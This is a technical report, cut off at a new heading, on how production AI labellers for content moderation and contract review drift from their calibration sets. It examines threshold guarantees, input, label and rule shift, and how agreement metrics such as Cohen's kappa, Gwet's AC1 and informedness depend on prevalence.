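# Distribution drift in production AI labellers: changing inputs, changing rules and adapting users

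## What an AI labeller is and what its calibration set promises

An AI labeller is a model used in production to label posts, images, contract clauses or other material, in place of human reviewers or alongside them. The term includes the model's prompt and thresholds, because changing either can also change the labels. Social platforms use AI labellers to find or count posts that break their rules. Legal departments use them to find contract terms that their company does not accept.

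An organisation trusts such a labeller because human reviewers and the labeller have labelled the same hundreds or thousands of items, and someone has counted how often their labels match. These items are called the calibration set, gold set or golden set. The human label that counts as correct is the reference label, and it is correct only under a stated version of the rule. The comparison happens once or every so often, but the labeller runs every day on new items, most of which no person has looked at, so the organisation is using a measurement on old items to support a claim about new ones.

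### From item to action

In a typical system, software places an item, such as a post with an image and a caption, in a prompt next to the written rule. A language model returns a label, often with a short reason and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the system accepts the label and may act on it, for example by removing the post or approving a clause. Otherwise, the item goes to a human reviewer or to a stronger and more expensive model. Raising the threshold gives people more work but lets fewer errors through unreviewed.

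Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, runs a labeller for measurement. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how the company estimates, each day, the share of views that went to content violating a given policy. For items j with C_j views each, and Y_j equal to 1 if the item violates the policy and 0 if not, the quantity is

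θ = Σ C_j Y_j / Σ C_j

Violations are rare, so nearly all the items in a plain random sample would be harmless. Pinterest instead samples items with a probability that rises with their views and with a risk score from its existing safety models. It adds a small constant to the score so that every item can be selected. The estimate divides each sampled item's contribution by the item's probability of selection, so an item ten times as likely to be selected counts a tenth as much. A poor risk score makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. In three policy areas, this method raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 compared with sampling by views alone.

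A language model that can read images then receives the picture or video frames, the title and other text, and a policy description that subject experts have reviewed. It returns a label, a reason and a confidence score. Before a new metric goes live, the team tests the model and prompt on an expert-labelled gold set and compares the resulting prevalence figure with one from a majority vote of three human reviewers. The difference must fall within a tolerance set for that policy. After launch, people keep labelling a random part of the daily sample.

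The savings are large, but Pinterest's figures for them vary. Dobi and colleagues report that labelling was about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than with human review alone, but elsewhere in the same paper they put the cost per thousand labels about 95% lower, a factor of about 20. A companion paper, *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026), reports that labelling was over 30 times cheaper and 10 times faster than collecting three human labels per item. Pinterest publishes no absolute costs, so outsiders cannot reconcile the figures. Dobi and colleagues also measured quality using F1, a score that combines precision and recall. A majority vote of three language-model calls came within 1.8 points of a single trained reviewer in one policy area and within 0.6 in another.

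In contract review, the rule comes from a playbook, an organisation's written positions on which contract terms it accepts, negotiates or refuses. *PolicyGuard* (Malik, Singh and Azad, 2026) describes a clause checker, built at Fujitsu's research arm, that tests non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) against one company's playbook. One rule flags definitions of confidential information so broad that the recipient would have to protect even routine material. It triggers if the definition covers written material without requiring a confidentiality mark, covers oral disclosures without requiring written confirmation, or waives marking entirely. A language model answers five true-or-false questions about the clause and supplies the supporting text, and a logic solver applies the rule to the answers. The finding carries a severity rating (high for this rule), and a qualified person reviews it before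 anyone negotiates or approves.

Malik and colleagues tested the checker on 95 playbook guidelines and five real NDAs, which makes 475 decisions, with reference labels that the company's legal and business reviewers had produced or verified. PolicyGuard matched those labels 93.4% of the time. The same model, GPT-4.1, given only the guideline and the contract in a prompt, matched 75.8%, and it erred mostly by flagging clauses that were fine. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models do better from the raw playbook: Claude Opus 4.6 reached 85.0% on a subset of 40 guidelines and four contracts. A checker that called everything compliant would have scored 86.5% on the full set, so a high match rate can mean very little when most items belong to one class. (The paper's text puts the compliant share at roughly 70%, which that baseline contradicts.)

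Pinterest's labels trigger no enforcement, and Malik and colleagues intend theirs for a human reader. In systems where a label leads directly to a removal or an approval, usually no person sees the item, and the calibration set is the main evidence that the label was right.

### Building the calibration set

Having experts label a random sample of live items doesn't work for rare violations. If one post in a thousand violates a policy, a random sample of 1,000 posts contains about one violation, which is too few to estimate what share of violations the labeller catches. Ambiguous cases, where labellers are most likely to make mistakes, may be just as rare.

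Builders of calibration sets therefore seek out rare content and edge cases. Tian and colleagues report that Pinterest's golden set oversamples both, and that the set for adult content is well balanced between violating and allowed items. To choose what the experts label next, the team trains a model to predict, from a numerical representation of an item's image, how likely the item is to be in the golden set already. The experts label low-scoring items first because these are unlike anything in the set. The team also sorts content into 256 visual clusters and tracks how many of them the set includes and how far its mix differs from live traffic, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1.

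Contract datasets also rely on expensive labour. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the test portion of CUAD, a public dataset of commercial contracts in which law students with 70 to 100 hours of special training marked 41 types of clause, supervised by experienced lawyers. The test portion has 4,128 pairs of a contract and a question, and in 30% of them the contract contains a relevant clause. CUAD records where a clause is but not whether a particular company accepts it, so a legal department that needs to know this has to label contracts against its own playbook. Malik and colleagues remark that playbooks change too often for labelled examples of every policy to be practical, which is a reason to expect small calibration sets in this field.

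Oversampling hard items makes the disagreement rate on a calibration set higher than the rate in production. Suppose a labeller disagrees with experts on 2% of easy items and 20% of hard ones. Its disagreement rate is 11% on a calibration set that is half hard and 2.9% on live traffic with 5% hard items. Both figures are correct, but only the second describes the daily work. Estimating it requires either a known live mix to reweight by or a separate sample drawn from live traffic. Dobi and colleagues take the second approach, estimating the labeller's error rates on validation items that come from the same probability draw as the daily sample. An expert-built golden set is still useful for finding where a labeller fails.

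### The agreement guarantee

Given a suitable calibration set, the threshold follows from a calculation. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, a paper that appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, worked out a version with a formal guarantee. Their models judge which of two texts people would prefer, but the mathematics applies equally to a labeller that says "violates" or "allowed". Let x be an item, f(x) the labeller's label, y the reference label, c(x) the confidence score and λ the threshold. The guarantee is

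P( f(x) = y | c(x) ≥ λ ) ≥ 1 − α

The procedure picks a threshold such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the labeller disagrees with humans on at most a share α of the items at or above it. The guarantee is probabilistic because the calibration set is a sample, which may by chance make the labeller look more accurate than it is.

Suppose 500 calibration items lie above some threshold, and the labeller disagrees with the reference label on 20 of them. The observed disagreement rate is 4%, but the true rate could be higher. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of seeing 20 or fewer disagreements in 500 falls to 5%. Calculated exactly from the binomial distribution, it is just under 5.8%. An organisation that tolerates 6% disagreement may therefore use this threshold, but one that tolerates only 5% would need to see 16 or fewer disagreements.

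Jung and colleagues begin with a high threshold, such as 0.999, and compute this bound. They lower the threshold step by step until the bound exceeds α, then keep the last value that passed. Testing in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure lets them try many thresholds without a statistical penalty for each one. Items that score below the threshold go to a stronger model with its own threshold, and if no model is confident enough, the system gives no label.

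The safety margin in the bound makes a large difference in practice. On a set of paired summaries, with 500 calibration items, a target of 90% agreement and δ = 0.1, the method met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits of the data, while labelling 55.7% of the items. When the researchers used GPT-4 and left out the margin, choosing the threshold at which the observed error fell below 10%, only 47.5% of splits met the target. Taking GPT-4's stated confidence at face value, with a threshold of 0.9, met it in 42.0%. A model's stated confidence is therefore useful for ranking items, but a calibration set is needed to estimate the agreement rate at a given confidence.

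The method relies on a ranking in which higher confidence goes with lower disagreement, and that ranking can fail. In *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the relation weakens as the number of options grows. They scored violations of the expected order on a scale where 0 is perfect and about 0.5 is random. For one judge model, Qwen2.5-72B, the score on summaries rose from 0.14 with five candidates to 0.34 with twenty. Their task was to choose the best of several texts, so the result applies only by analogy to a labeller with twenty policy categories, but I would not assume that such a labeller is exempt.

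Jung and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the calibration items are independent draws from the same distribution as the items the model will judge later. Such guarantees often require only a weaker condition, exchangeability, which *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) defines as a joint distribution of calibration and test items that stays the same under any reordering. Under this condition, if someone shuffled the calibration items in with today's live items, no statistical pattern would distinguish the two groups.

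The binomial calculation also assumes that decisions are independent, but decisions about the same contract can be correlated. The 475 decisions in the PolicyGuard evaluation come from five documents, and one document's odd drafting can affect dozens of them. A bound that treated them as 475 independent draws would be too optimistic.

Some breaches do more damage than others. Jung and colleagues calibrated on answers from one group of chatbots and tested on answers from another, and the guarantee still held in more than 90% of runs at every target level. That is a mild change, since the questions and the human raters were of the same kind as before. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports a harsher test, in which the mix of items shifted towards hard ones and a single overall guarantee failed in 31–39% of trials. Separate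 thresholds for each group of items kept errors at or near the permitted level, which helps if the groups are known in advance. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests monitoring for drift and recalibrating once it passes a set limit. Recalibrating takes little computation, but it can only reflect new conditions if people have labelled the new items.

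### Three routes away from the calibration set

The ways in which live work can depart from the calibration set become clearer when one splits the joint distribution of items and reference labels into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x)

P(x) describes which items arrive and how often. P(y | x) describes how people would label an item under the rule as they currently read it.

**Input shift** is a change in the input distribution P(x) while the labelling rule stays the same. If P(y | x) also stays fixed, statisticians call it covariate shift. Input shift happens when, for example, a platform opens in a new country or a legal department begins to receive contracts from an unfamiliar industry. Experts would label any given item as before, but the labeller now receives more or fewer of the items it handles badly.

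Label shift is a related case, in which the share of violations P(y) changes but the mix of content within violating posts and within allowed posts, P(x | y), stays the same. If x is only what the labeller sees, and doesn't fully determine whether a post is a violation, label shift can change P(y | x) even though nobody has changed the rule. Suppose a phrase occurs in 20% of violating posts and 1% of allowed ones. When 1% of posts violate the policy, a post with the phrase has a 17% chance of being a violation. When 5% do, the chance is 51%. This report counts label shift as input shift because the rule stays the same.

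**Task-definition shift** is a change in P(y | x) caused by a change in the rule's wording or in how people interpret it. Statisticians usually call this concept drift, though some writers use that term for any change over time. One PolicyGuard rule flags an NDA that allows more than ten days for written confirmation of an oral disclosure. If the company decided to accept thirty days, a clause with a thirty-day limit would become compliant even though its text hadn't changed. The old reference label would then be wrong, as would a labeller that still agreed with it.

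In **adversarial adaptation**, the people who submit items learn what the labeller lets through and write accordingly, so x depends on f. For example, a spammer respells a banned word, or a counterparty's lawyer finds a phrasing that the clause checker passes. If x stands for the whole item and the rule is unchanged, this is formally a change in P(x), and one could call it covariate shift.

The cause still matters, because it affects how many of the new items the labeller gets wrong. A new country brings some items that the labeller gets right and some that it gets wrong. People trying to get past the labeller concentrate on items it gets wrong, preferably with confidence above the threshold. In the example above, the labeller has 4% disagreement. If items with a disguise that it always mislabels grow to 3% of accepted items, disagreement rises to about 6.9%, which exceeds the 5.8% bound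 even though the other 97% of accepted items have not changed. Reweighting the old calibration set will not help if it contains no disguised items. Once the company repairs the labeller, the same people have a reason to look for another disguise, whereas users in a new country have no such reason.

**Labeller change** can also cause the same fall in agreement, even when P(x) and P(y | x) stay fixed. A new model version, an edited prompt or a pipeline fault alters f itself. On one of Pinterest's gold sets, Dobi and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6's recall (the share of violations it caught) was 14 points below a single human reviewer's, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's was 4 points above. Swapping one model for the other would move recall by 18 points on the same items under the same rule. Pinterest therefore pins model versions where it can and tests every update on a gold set.

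Even a pinned model's output can vary between runs. Malik and colleagues ran the prompt-only checker ten times at temperature zero, the setting meant to make output repeatable. It got 76.1% of decisions right in an average run, but only 69.1% of decisions were right in all ten runs.

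## What each agreement metric measures, and how it depends on the share of violations

Under label shift, when only the share of violations changes, some agreement metrics fall steeply, some rise slightly and some do not change. This matters from the first day of live use, because calibration sets usually contain a much higher share of violations than live traffic. A company that compares metrics from the two may therefore think its labeller is failing badly when it works as well as before.

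### Four counts and the metrics built on them

For a yes-or-no label, the common agreement metrics all come from four counts. The table gives these counts for 10,000 posts and a labeller that flags 90% of violating posts and passes 95% of allowed ones, assuming for now that the reference labels are correct. Prevalence, the true share of posts that violate the rule, is 20% in one case, as in a calibration set, and 2% in the other, as in live traffic.

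| | Violating (20%) | Allowed (20%) | Violating (2%) | Allowed (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller flags | 1,800 | 400 | 180 | 490 |
| Labeller passes | 200 | 7,600 | 20 | 9,310 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of violating posts that the labeller flags, here 1,800 of 2,000, or 0.90. Specificity is the share of allowed posts that it passes, here 7,600 of 8,000, or 0.95. Each is calculated from a single column, so it stays the same when the columns grow or shrink. Informedness, or Youden's J, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, here 0.85. A labeller that flags posts at random has an informedness of 0, and a perfect one has 1.

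Precision and raw agreement both combine counts from the two columns. Precision is the share of flagged posts that really violate, here 1,800 of 2,200, or 0.82. Raw agreement is the share of all posts on which the labeller and the reference match, here 9,400 of 10,000, or 0.94.

A rater who pays no attention can reach high raw agreement, like the clause checker that calls everything compliant. Bland illustrates this in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of a medical statistics textbook, with invented observers who answer yes or no about 100 subjects. Observers A and B each answer yes for 20 subjects, 10 of them the same. Observer C answers no every time. B and C both match A on 80 subjects.

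Cohen's kappa is meant to tell B from C. It compares the observed agreement a with e, the agreement that two raters would reach if they labelled independently but each kept their own rate of yes answers:

κ = (a − e) / (1 − e)

Observer B gets a kappa of 0.37 and observer C gets 0. The statistician Kilem Gwet later proposed a coefficient called AC1, which has the same form but puts a different quantity in place of e:

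AC1 = (a − g) / (1 − g), where g = 2m(1 − m)

Here m is the average of the two raters' rates of yes answers.

### Kappa from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence

Kappa's dependence on prevalence becomes visible when one writes it in terms of the labeller's error rates. Let p be the prevalence, Se the sensitivity, Sp the specificity and J the informedness. The share of posts that the labeller flags is

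q = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

A share p·Se of all posts is both violating and flagged. If the labels had nothing to do with the posts, that share would be p·q. The difference is p(Se − q), and substituting the expression for q turns it into p(1 − p)J. Posts that are both allowed and passed exceed their chance level by the same amount, because the row and column totals are fixed. Observed agreement therefore exceeds chance agreement by a − e = 2p(1 − p)J. The denominator, 1 − e, is the chance that independent raters disagree, which happens when exactly one of them picks "violates". So

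κ = 2p(1 − p)J / [p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)]

On a balanced calibration set, where prevalence is 50%, this formula reduces to κ = J, so kappa equals informedness. At 20% prevalence, kappa is 0.272 / 0.332, or 0.82. At 2%, it is 0.0333 / 0.0843, or 0.40.

The next table sets the metrics side by side. Its last column is for a broken labeller that passes everything, at 2% prevalence.

| Metric | At 20% | At 2% | Passes everything, at 2% |
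|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.940 | 0.949 | 0.980 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 |
| Precision | 0.82 | 0.27 | undefined |
| F1 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.82 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Informedness | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |

Raw agreement is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by prevalence. As violations become rarer, it moves towards specificity, which is higher here. Precision falls sharply because false positives now come from 9,800 allowed posts and true positives from only 200 violating ones.

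False positives are also the main reason kappa is low. If the labeller's specificity were 0.99 instead of 0.95, kappa at 2% prevalence would be 0.75. Raising sensitivity from 0.90 to 1.00 while specificity stayed at 0.95 would raise kappa only to 0.43. A team that wants a better kappa on rare violations should therefore look at what the labeller wrongly flags.

If prevalence had stayed at 20% and specificity at 0.95, sensitivity would have had to fall from 0.90 to about 0.38 for kappa to reach 0.40. The labeller would then have been missing more than three in five violations. Someone who sees only kappa cannot tell whether the labeller became that much worse or violations were just rarer that month.

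All this assumes pure label shift. In practice the kinds of items often change too, and then sensitivity and specificity move as well.

### What informedness is good for

The stability of informedness has led some researchers to recommend it as the main measure of a labeller. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, write mostly from Meta, where teams use model judges to compare how often different chatbots break a policy. The share that a judge flags is q, as above, so if true prevalence differs by Δp between two chatbots, the flagged share differs by J·Δp. Informedness is thus the fraction of a real difference that survives measurement. In the example, true prevalence falls by 18 points and the flagged share falls from 22% to 6.7%, which is 15.3 points, or 85% of 18. (The flagged share at 2% prevalence is also more than three times too high, an error that a company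 can correct if it knows the labeller's error rates.)

Collot and colleagues recommend reporting balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks labellers in the same order as informedness. They describe two judges tested on 1,000 items, 8.3% of them violations. Judge A has a sensitivity of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85, and Judge B has a sensitivity of 0.57 and a specificity of 0.92. B scores higher on raw agreement and F1, but Collot and colleagues call A the better judge because its informedness is higher, at 0.61 to B's 0.49.

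That conclusion leaves out sampling noise. A judge with many false positives gives a noisier flagged share, which makes small changes in prevalence harder to detect. Dividing informedness by the standard deviation of a single flag, √(q(1 − q)), gives 1.55 for A and 1.53 for B, practically a tie. At 1% prevalence, B would be ahead, 1.81 to 1.71. Still, in a simulation of 100,000 scenarios, choosing by balanced accuracy gave the judge that best ranked a set of chatbots 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for raw agreement and 61.7% for F1. However, the simulated judges' sensitivities and false positive rates were drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, so many of the judges were no better than guessing. A company choosing between two decent labellers should expect a smaller advantage from balanced accuracy.

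Informedness also gives the two error rates equal weight, though they rarely affect the work equally. In 10,000 live posts at 2% prevalence, a loss of 0.05 in sensitivity means 10 more missed violations, while a loss of 0.05 in specificity means 490 more allowed posts flagged. Informedness falls by 0.05 in both cases. If someone lowers the labeller's threshold for flagging so that sensitivity rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and specificity falls from 0.95 to 0.90, informedness does not change, but the number of flagged posts rises from 670 to 1,170. It is safer to report sensitivity and specificity separately, as Collot and colleagues also advise for high-stakes uses.

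### The dispute over kappa

Medical statisticians have argued about kappa and prevalence for decades. Thompson and Walter (1988), in *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient*, discussed how strongly kappa depends on prevalence. Two years later, Feinstein and Cicchetti described two results they called paradoxes. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) reproduce both with small examples in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*.

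One paradox is that kappa can be low when agreement is high. In two of Shankar and Bangdiwala's examples, the raters agree on 85% of cases, but kappa is 0.70 when both use the two categories about equally and 0.32 when both put most cases in the same category. The other is that kappa can be higher when the raters say yes at different rates. With 60% agreement, kappa is 0.17 if the raters say yes equally often and 0.26 if one says yes twice as often as the other.

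The second result is less strange than it looks, because the raters with unequal yes rates do predict each other's answers better. With either rater as the reference, informedness is about 0.3 for them and 0.17 for the raters whose yes rates match. The yes rates differ because one rater has a lower threshold for saying yes.

As a remedy, Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement on positive and negative decisions separately. For a yes-or-no label, their index of positive agreement is the same calculation as F1. In the running example, it falls from 0.86 to 0.41, while negative agreement rises from 0.96 to 0.97. Unlike kappa alone, the two values show which decisions the labellers disagree on more, but they still depend on prevalence.

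Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, went further and blamed the chance correction itself. Gwet assumes that raters give the right answer when they know it and otherwise flip a coin. Agreement by chance can then occur only on items where at least one rater flips a coin, and on those items it occurs half the time. Nobody can observe which items those are, so Gwet estimates their share from how evenly the raters use the two categories, as 4m(1 − m). Half of that share is the g in the formula for AC1. When nearly all labels fall in one category, this estimate is close to zero, so AC1 removes almost nothing from the raw agreement.

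In Gwet's motivating example, two raters sort 125 people by whether a trait is present. They agree on 118 (94.4%), all in the common category. One rater puts two people in the rare category, and the other puts five different people there. Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03. Gwet considers this plainly wrong and argues that such raters should count as reliable. But if the rare category were "violates the policy", the two reviewers would not agree on a single violation, and a moderation team would have good reason to call their agreement poor.

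Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, make the opposing case. They point out that 2m(1 − m) is the probability that two independent raters with the same yes rate will disagree, so AC1 compares observed agreement with expected disagreement. For a given raw agreement, AC1 therefore rises as one category becomes rarer, even though chance agreement also becomes more likely. Suppose two raters each say yes 90% of the time and agree on 80% of cases, the lowest agreement possible at those rates. AC1 is 0.76 and kappa is −0.11. Bland's observers show the same problem. Observer C, who always answers no, gets an AC1 of 0.76, while observer B, who picks out some of the right subjects, gets 0.71.

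Gwet also claimed that AC1 has less bias than kappa. Vach and Gerke reply that the "true" value in that comparison comes from Gwet's own model of knowing and guessing, so AC1 was bound to come closer to it. The model fits an AI labeller especially badly, because it assumes that every label not given at random is correct. A language model that misreads a slang term will mislabel it repeatedly, often with high confidence, and these errors are not random.

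Vach had already defended kappa in a 2005 paper, *The dependence of Cohen's kappa on the prevalence does not matter*. Vach and Gerke repeat its argument that any reasonable measure of agreement has to depend on prevalence, because the same raw agreement is a greater achievement when the categories are balanced.

The choice of coefficient also affects how a result is described. On a popular scale by Landis and Koch, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and one above 0.80 is "almost perfect", so the unchanged labeller drops from almost perfect to fair. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), a study of psychiatric diagnoses that Gwet co-authored, applied the scale to AC1 as well, and many others have done the same. Vach and Gerke object that Landis and Koch devised the scale for kappa, and AC1 is usually higher on the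 same data. A labeller that fails on kappa could therefore pass if a company switched to AC1 and kept the same pass mark.

### What this means for monitoring

For a company that watches one labeller over time, Feinstein, Cicchetti and Gwet are right that a fall in kappa may have nothing to do with the labeller. Kappas from samples with different shares of violations are not comparable. For example, an alarm set at 0.70 using a calibration set with 20% violations would go off at once in live traffic with 2%, and would stay on.

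Vach and Gerke are right about the more dangerous error, missing a real failure. If a software fault made the labeller pass everything, raw agreement at 2% prevalence would rise from 0.949 to 0.980 and AC1 from 0.94 to 0.98. The B-statistic, the alternative Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer, would also rise, from 0.95 to 0.98. A dashboard built on any of these three would show an improvement, whereas kappa and informedness would fall to zero.

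The fall in kappa from 0.82 to 0.40 reflects a real loss for people who act on the labels. When the share of violations drops from 20% to 2%, nearly three in four flags are wrong, even though the labeller's error rates are the same. Automatically removing flagged posts might have been tolerable at 20% but would be indefensible at 2%. AC1 rises over the same change, so it doesn't reflect this loss.

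A company can check whether prevalence explains a drop in kappa by calculating the kappa it should expect. It puts the sensitivity and specificity measured at calibration into the formula with the current prevalence, then compares the result with the kappa observed on live items. If the expected and observed values are both 0.40, prevalence explains the whole drop, but if the observed value is only 0.25, something else has changed as well. The method needs an unbiased estimate of current prevalence from random audits, which find so few violations that the observed kappa will be imprecise.

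### Human agreement as the benchmark

So far we have assumed that the reference labels are correct. Real reviewers make mistakes and read rules differently, which limits how well any labeller can match them. A labeller's agreement with people is therefore usually compared with the agreement between two people who label the same items separately. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) popularised this comparison in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They asked GPT-4 to pick the better of two chatbot answers to questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, and compared its choices with human votes. GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

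Human agreement depends on prevalence too. Bland gives a formula for two observers who are each correct with the same probability r, whatever the true answer, and who err independently:

κ = p(1 − p) / [r(1 − r)/(2r − 1)² + p(1 − p)]

Two reviewers who are each right 95% of the time agree on 90.5% of posts, whatever share of posts violates the policy. Their kappa is 0.73 when 20% of posts are violations and 0.25 when 2% are. When the labeller from the running example is compared with one of these reviewers instead of with the truth, its kappa is 0.70 at 20% and 0.24 at 2%. On either sample the labeller scores slightly below a second human, which is the correct conclusion. Comparing the labeller's 0.24 on live posts with the reviewers' 0.73 on the calibration sample would produce a false alarm, so the second human has to review the same live posts as the labeller.

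The benchmark also assumes that reviewers make mistakes independently. Two reviewers who learned the policy from the same misleading slide will agree on the same wrong labels, so their agreement will overstate their accuracy. A labeller that got those posts right would then seem worse than a second human. It therefore helps to have experts settle a sample of the disagreements, and to score both the labeller and an ordinary reviewer against the experts' labels, as Pinterest does on its gold sets.

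### Twenty-one model judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the largest recent comparison of raw agreement with kappa. In March and April 2026, the researchers ran 21 models from nine providers as judges on three public benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, with 2,391 comparisons labelled by human experts, raw agreement ranged from 0.79 to 0.85 and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. Raw agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every model. Norman and colleagues conclude that raw agreement seriously overstates how well judges discriminate, and they recommend kappa as the main figure to report.

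Chance correction cannot account for the whole gap between the published raw agreement of 0.85 and kappa of 0.48. Human experts on MT-Bench can choose the first answer, the second answer or a tie. The raw figure excludes comparisons that the humans called a tie, but kappa appears to include them. Norman and colleagues describe the three labels as balanced and put chance agreement at about one third, so a raw agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of 0.775. Chance agreement would have to be 0.71 to bring kappa down to the 0.48 they report, which is impossible when the human labels are split evenly three ways. More likely, the judges do badly on ties. With chance agreement at one third, a kappa of 0.48 implies a raw agreement of about 65% over all comparisons, including ties.

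Chance agreement is lowest when labels are balanced. For two raters who say yes equally often, it is 0.50 when they do so half the time and 0.96 when they do so 2% of the time. The study's explanation of why the gap varies between benchmarks also has the formula backwards, because it states that balanced labels raise chance agreement. The smallest average gap in the study, 10 points, is on RewardBench, where each judge must pick the better of two answers. The answers were in random order, so the correct choice was "first" about half the time. With two balanced labels, the gap should equal the disagreement rate. For Claude Sonnet 4, the gap is 5.8 points and the disagreement rate is 5.6%.

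Content moderation data is the opposite, with one very common label and one rare one. In the running example, the gap between raw agreement and kappa is 12 points at 20% prevalence and 55 points at 2%. The range of 34 to 41 points therefore can't be used to estimate how far a moderation labeller's raw agreement exceeds its kappa.

The study is more useful for showing how much an agreement figure depends on the dataset. On MT-Bench, all 21 models fall within a kappa range of 0.14, while on JudgeBench, whose labels record which answer is objectively correct, the same models range from 0.27 to 0.88. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench. MT-Bench's labels record human preferences, which differ from person to person. This limits how often even an excellent judge can match them, so an old model may score nearly as well as a new one. A company that calibrates on vague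 rules may have the same difficulty choosing between labellers.

A judge's consistency also doesn't show that it agrees with people. Norman and colleagues ran 16 of the judges several times on the same items, and Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a reliability of 0.992. It was also the most biased towards answers in a particular position, and its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.29.

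## Input shift: the material being labelled changes

In input shift, the rule stays the same but the items change. A company can predict more of the effect on agreement if its calibration set contains the kinds of items that now arrive.

### Changed proportions and new kinds

Suppose live items fall into groups, such as spam, political arguments and product reviews. Let w_k be the share of items in group k, and d_k the rate at which the labeller disagrees with experts in that group. The overall disagreement rate is

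D = Σ w_k d_k

If known kinds of item arrive in new proportions, the shares w_k change but the rates d_k do not. The labeller in the earlier example disagrees with experts on 2% of easy items and 20% of hard ones. With 5% hard items, its overall disagreement rate is 2.9%. If a news event raises the share of hard items to 15%, the rate rises to 4.7%. The company can calculate the new rate from its old labels once it knows the new shares. Agreement can also rise if easy items become more common.

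When a new kind of item appears, nobody has yet measured the labeller's disagreement rate on it. If such items make up 10% of live traffic and the labeller does as well as before on the rest, overall disagreement could be anywhere between 2.6% and 12.6%. Reweighting the old items can't narrow this range because none of them is of the new kind, so people have to label some of the new items.

Many kinds of material appear in the calibration set but are poorly covered. For example, the set might contain only three posts in Tagalog. Even if the labeller gets all three right, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its disagreement rate for Tagalog is 63%.

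The posts within a familiar group can also change. Political posts written after an election may contain names and insults that didn't exist when experts labelled the ones from before it. A company that tracks only the share of political posts would miss this change.

### Abusive language over time

Researchers who study abusive language generally expect classifiers to perform worse over time. *HALTT* (2026), a paper on building a lexicon of hateful terms that covers more than a century, reports that earlier studies consistently found sharp drops in performance on posts written long before or after the training data. *Before the Outrage* (2025), a review of research on predicting antisocial behaviour online, adds that these drops occur especially when events change the language. Much of this evidence comes from older and smaller models that learned the task from posts of one period, so the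 performance of a large language model that labels from a written policy may change differently over time.

*Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on English-language Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 that people had labelled as hateful or not. GPT-4o did best overall, but its F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, while its F1 on the other posts stayed at 0.74. Most other models showed a similar decline on hateful posts. The paper suggests that the models rely too much on older associations between words.

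However, most of GPT-4o's decline comes from a change in the sample. One of the 20 models, FLAN-T5-small, flagged nothing, so its F1 on non-hateful posts equals 2s/(1 + s), where s is the share of posts that are non-hateful. Its published scores imply that hateful posts made up about 50% of the sample in 2017 and 29% in 2022.

Given those shares, GPT-4o's F1 scores imply that it caught about 80% of hateful posts in both years. Its specificity fell from about 0.70 to 0.64. If both error rates had stayed the same, the change in shares would have lowered F1 on hateful posts to about 0.64. The rest of the decline is small, and the 2017 scores are consistent with a sample of about 120 posts, too few to establish a six-point difference in specificity.

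GPT-4o's training data also ran to October 2023, after the last of these posts was written, so the model could have learned the slang of every year in the test. But a production labeller must handle posts written after its training ended.

In *DriftGuard*, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) came closer to production conditions. They trained a small classifier on earlier data from Civil Comments, a public collection of online comments, and chose a threshold meant to catch 85% of toxic comments. On 6,500 comments from 2017, the classifier caught 84.5%, so its performance had hardly decayed. Three alarms still went off. One was for missed toxic comments, which rose by 1.2 percentage points to 7.7% of all comments. The other two were for attacks on people's identity, which rose by 3.3 points as a share of comments and also had a higher average score. A measure of overall change in the text was 0.08,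 far below its alarm level of 0.30.

Xin and colleagues conclude that the model had become more likely to miss toxic comments. But if it missed 15.5% of toxic comments and these misses were 7.7% of the sample, about half the sample must have been toxic. If recall was on target for the earlier comments, only about 43% of those were toxic. Nearly all the extra misses therefore occurred because there were more toxic comments to miss, and an increase in toxic comments would probably also bring more identity attacks. The researchers drew their samples by year and label, so the sampling may have caused the change in proportions. Their warning about overall measures is still sound, because a change confined to a small group of comments will barely affect a statistic computed over all of them.

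### New words and new meanings

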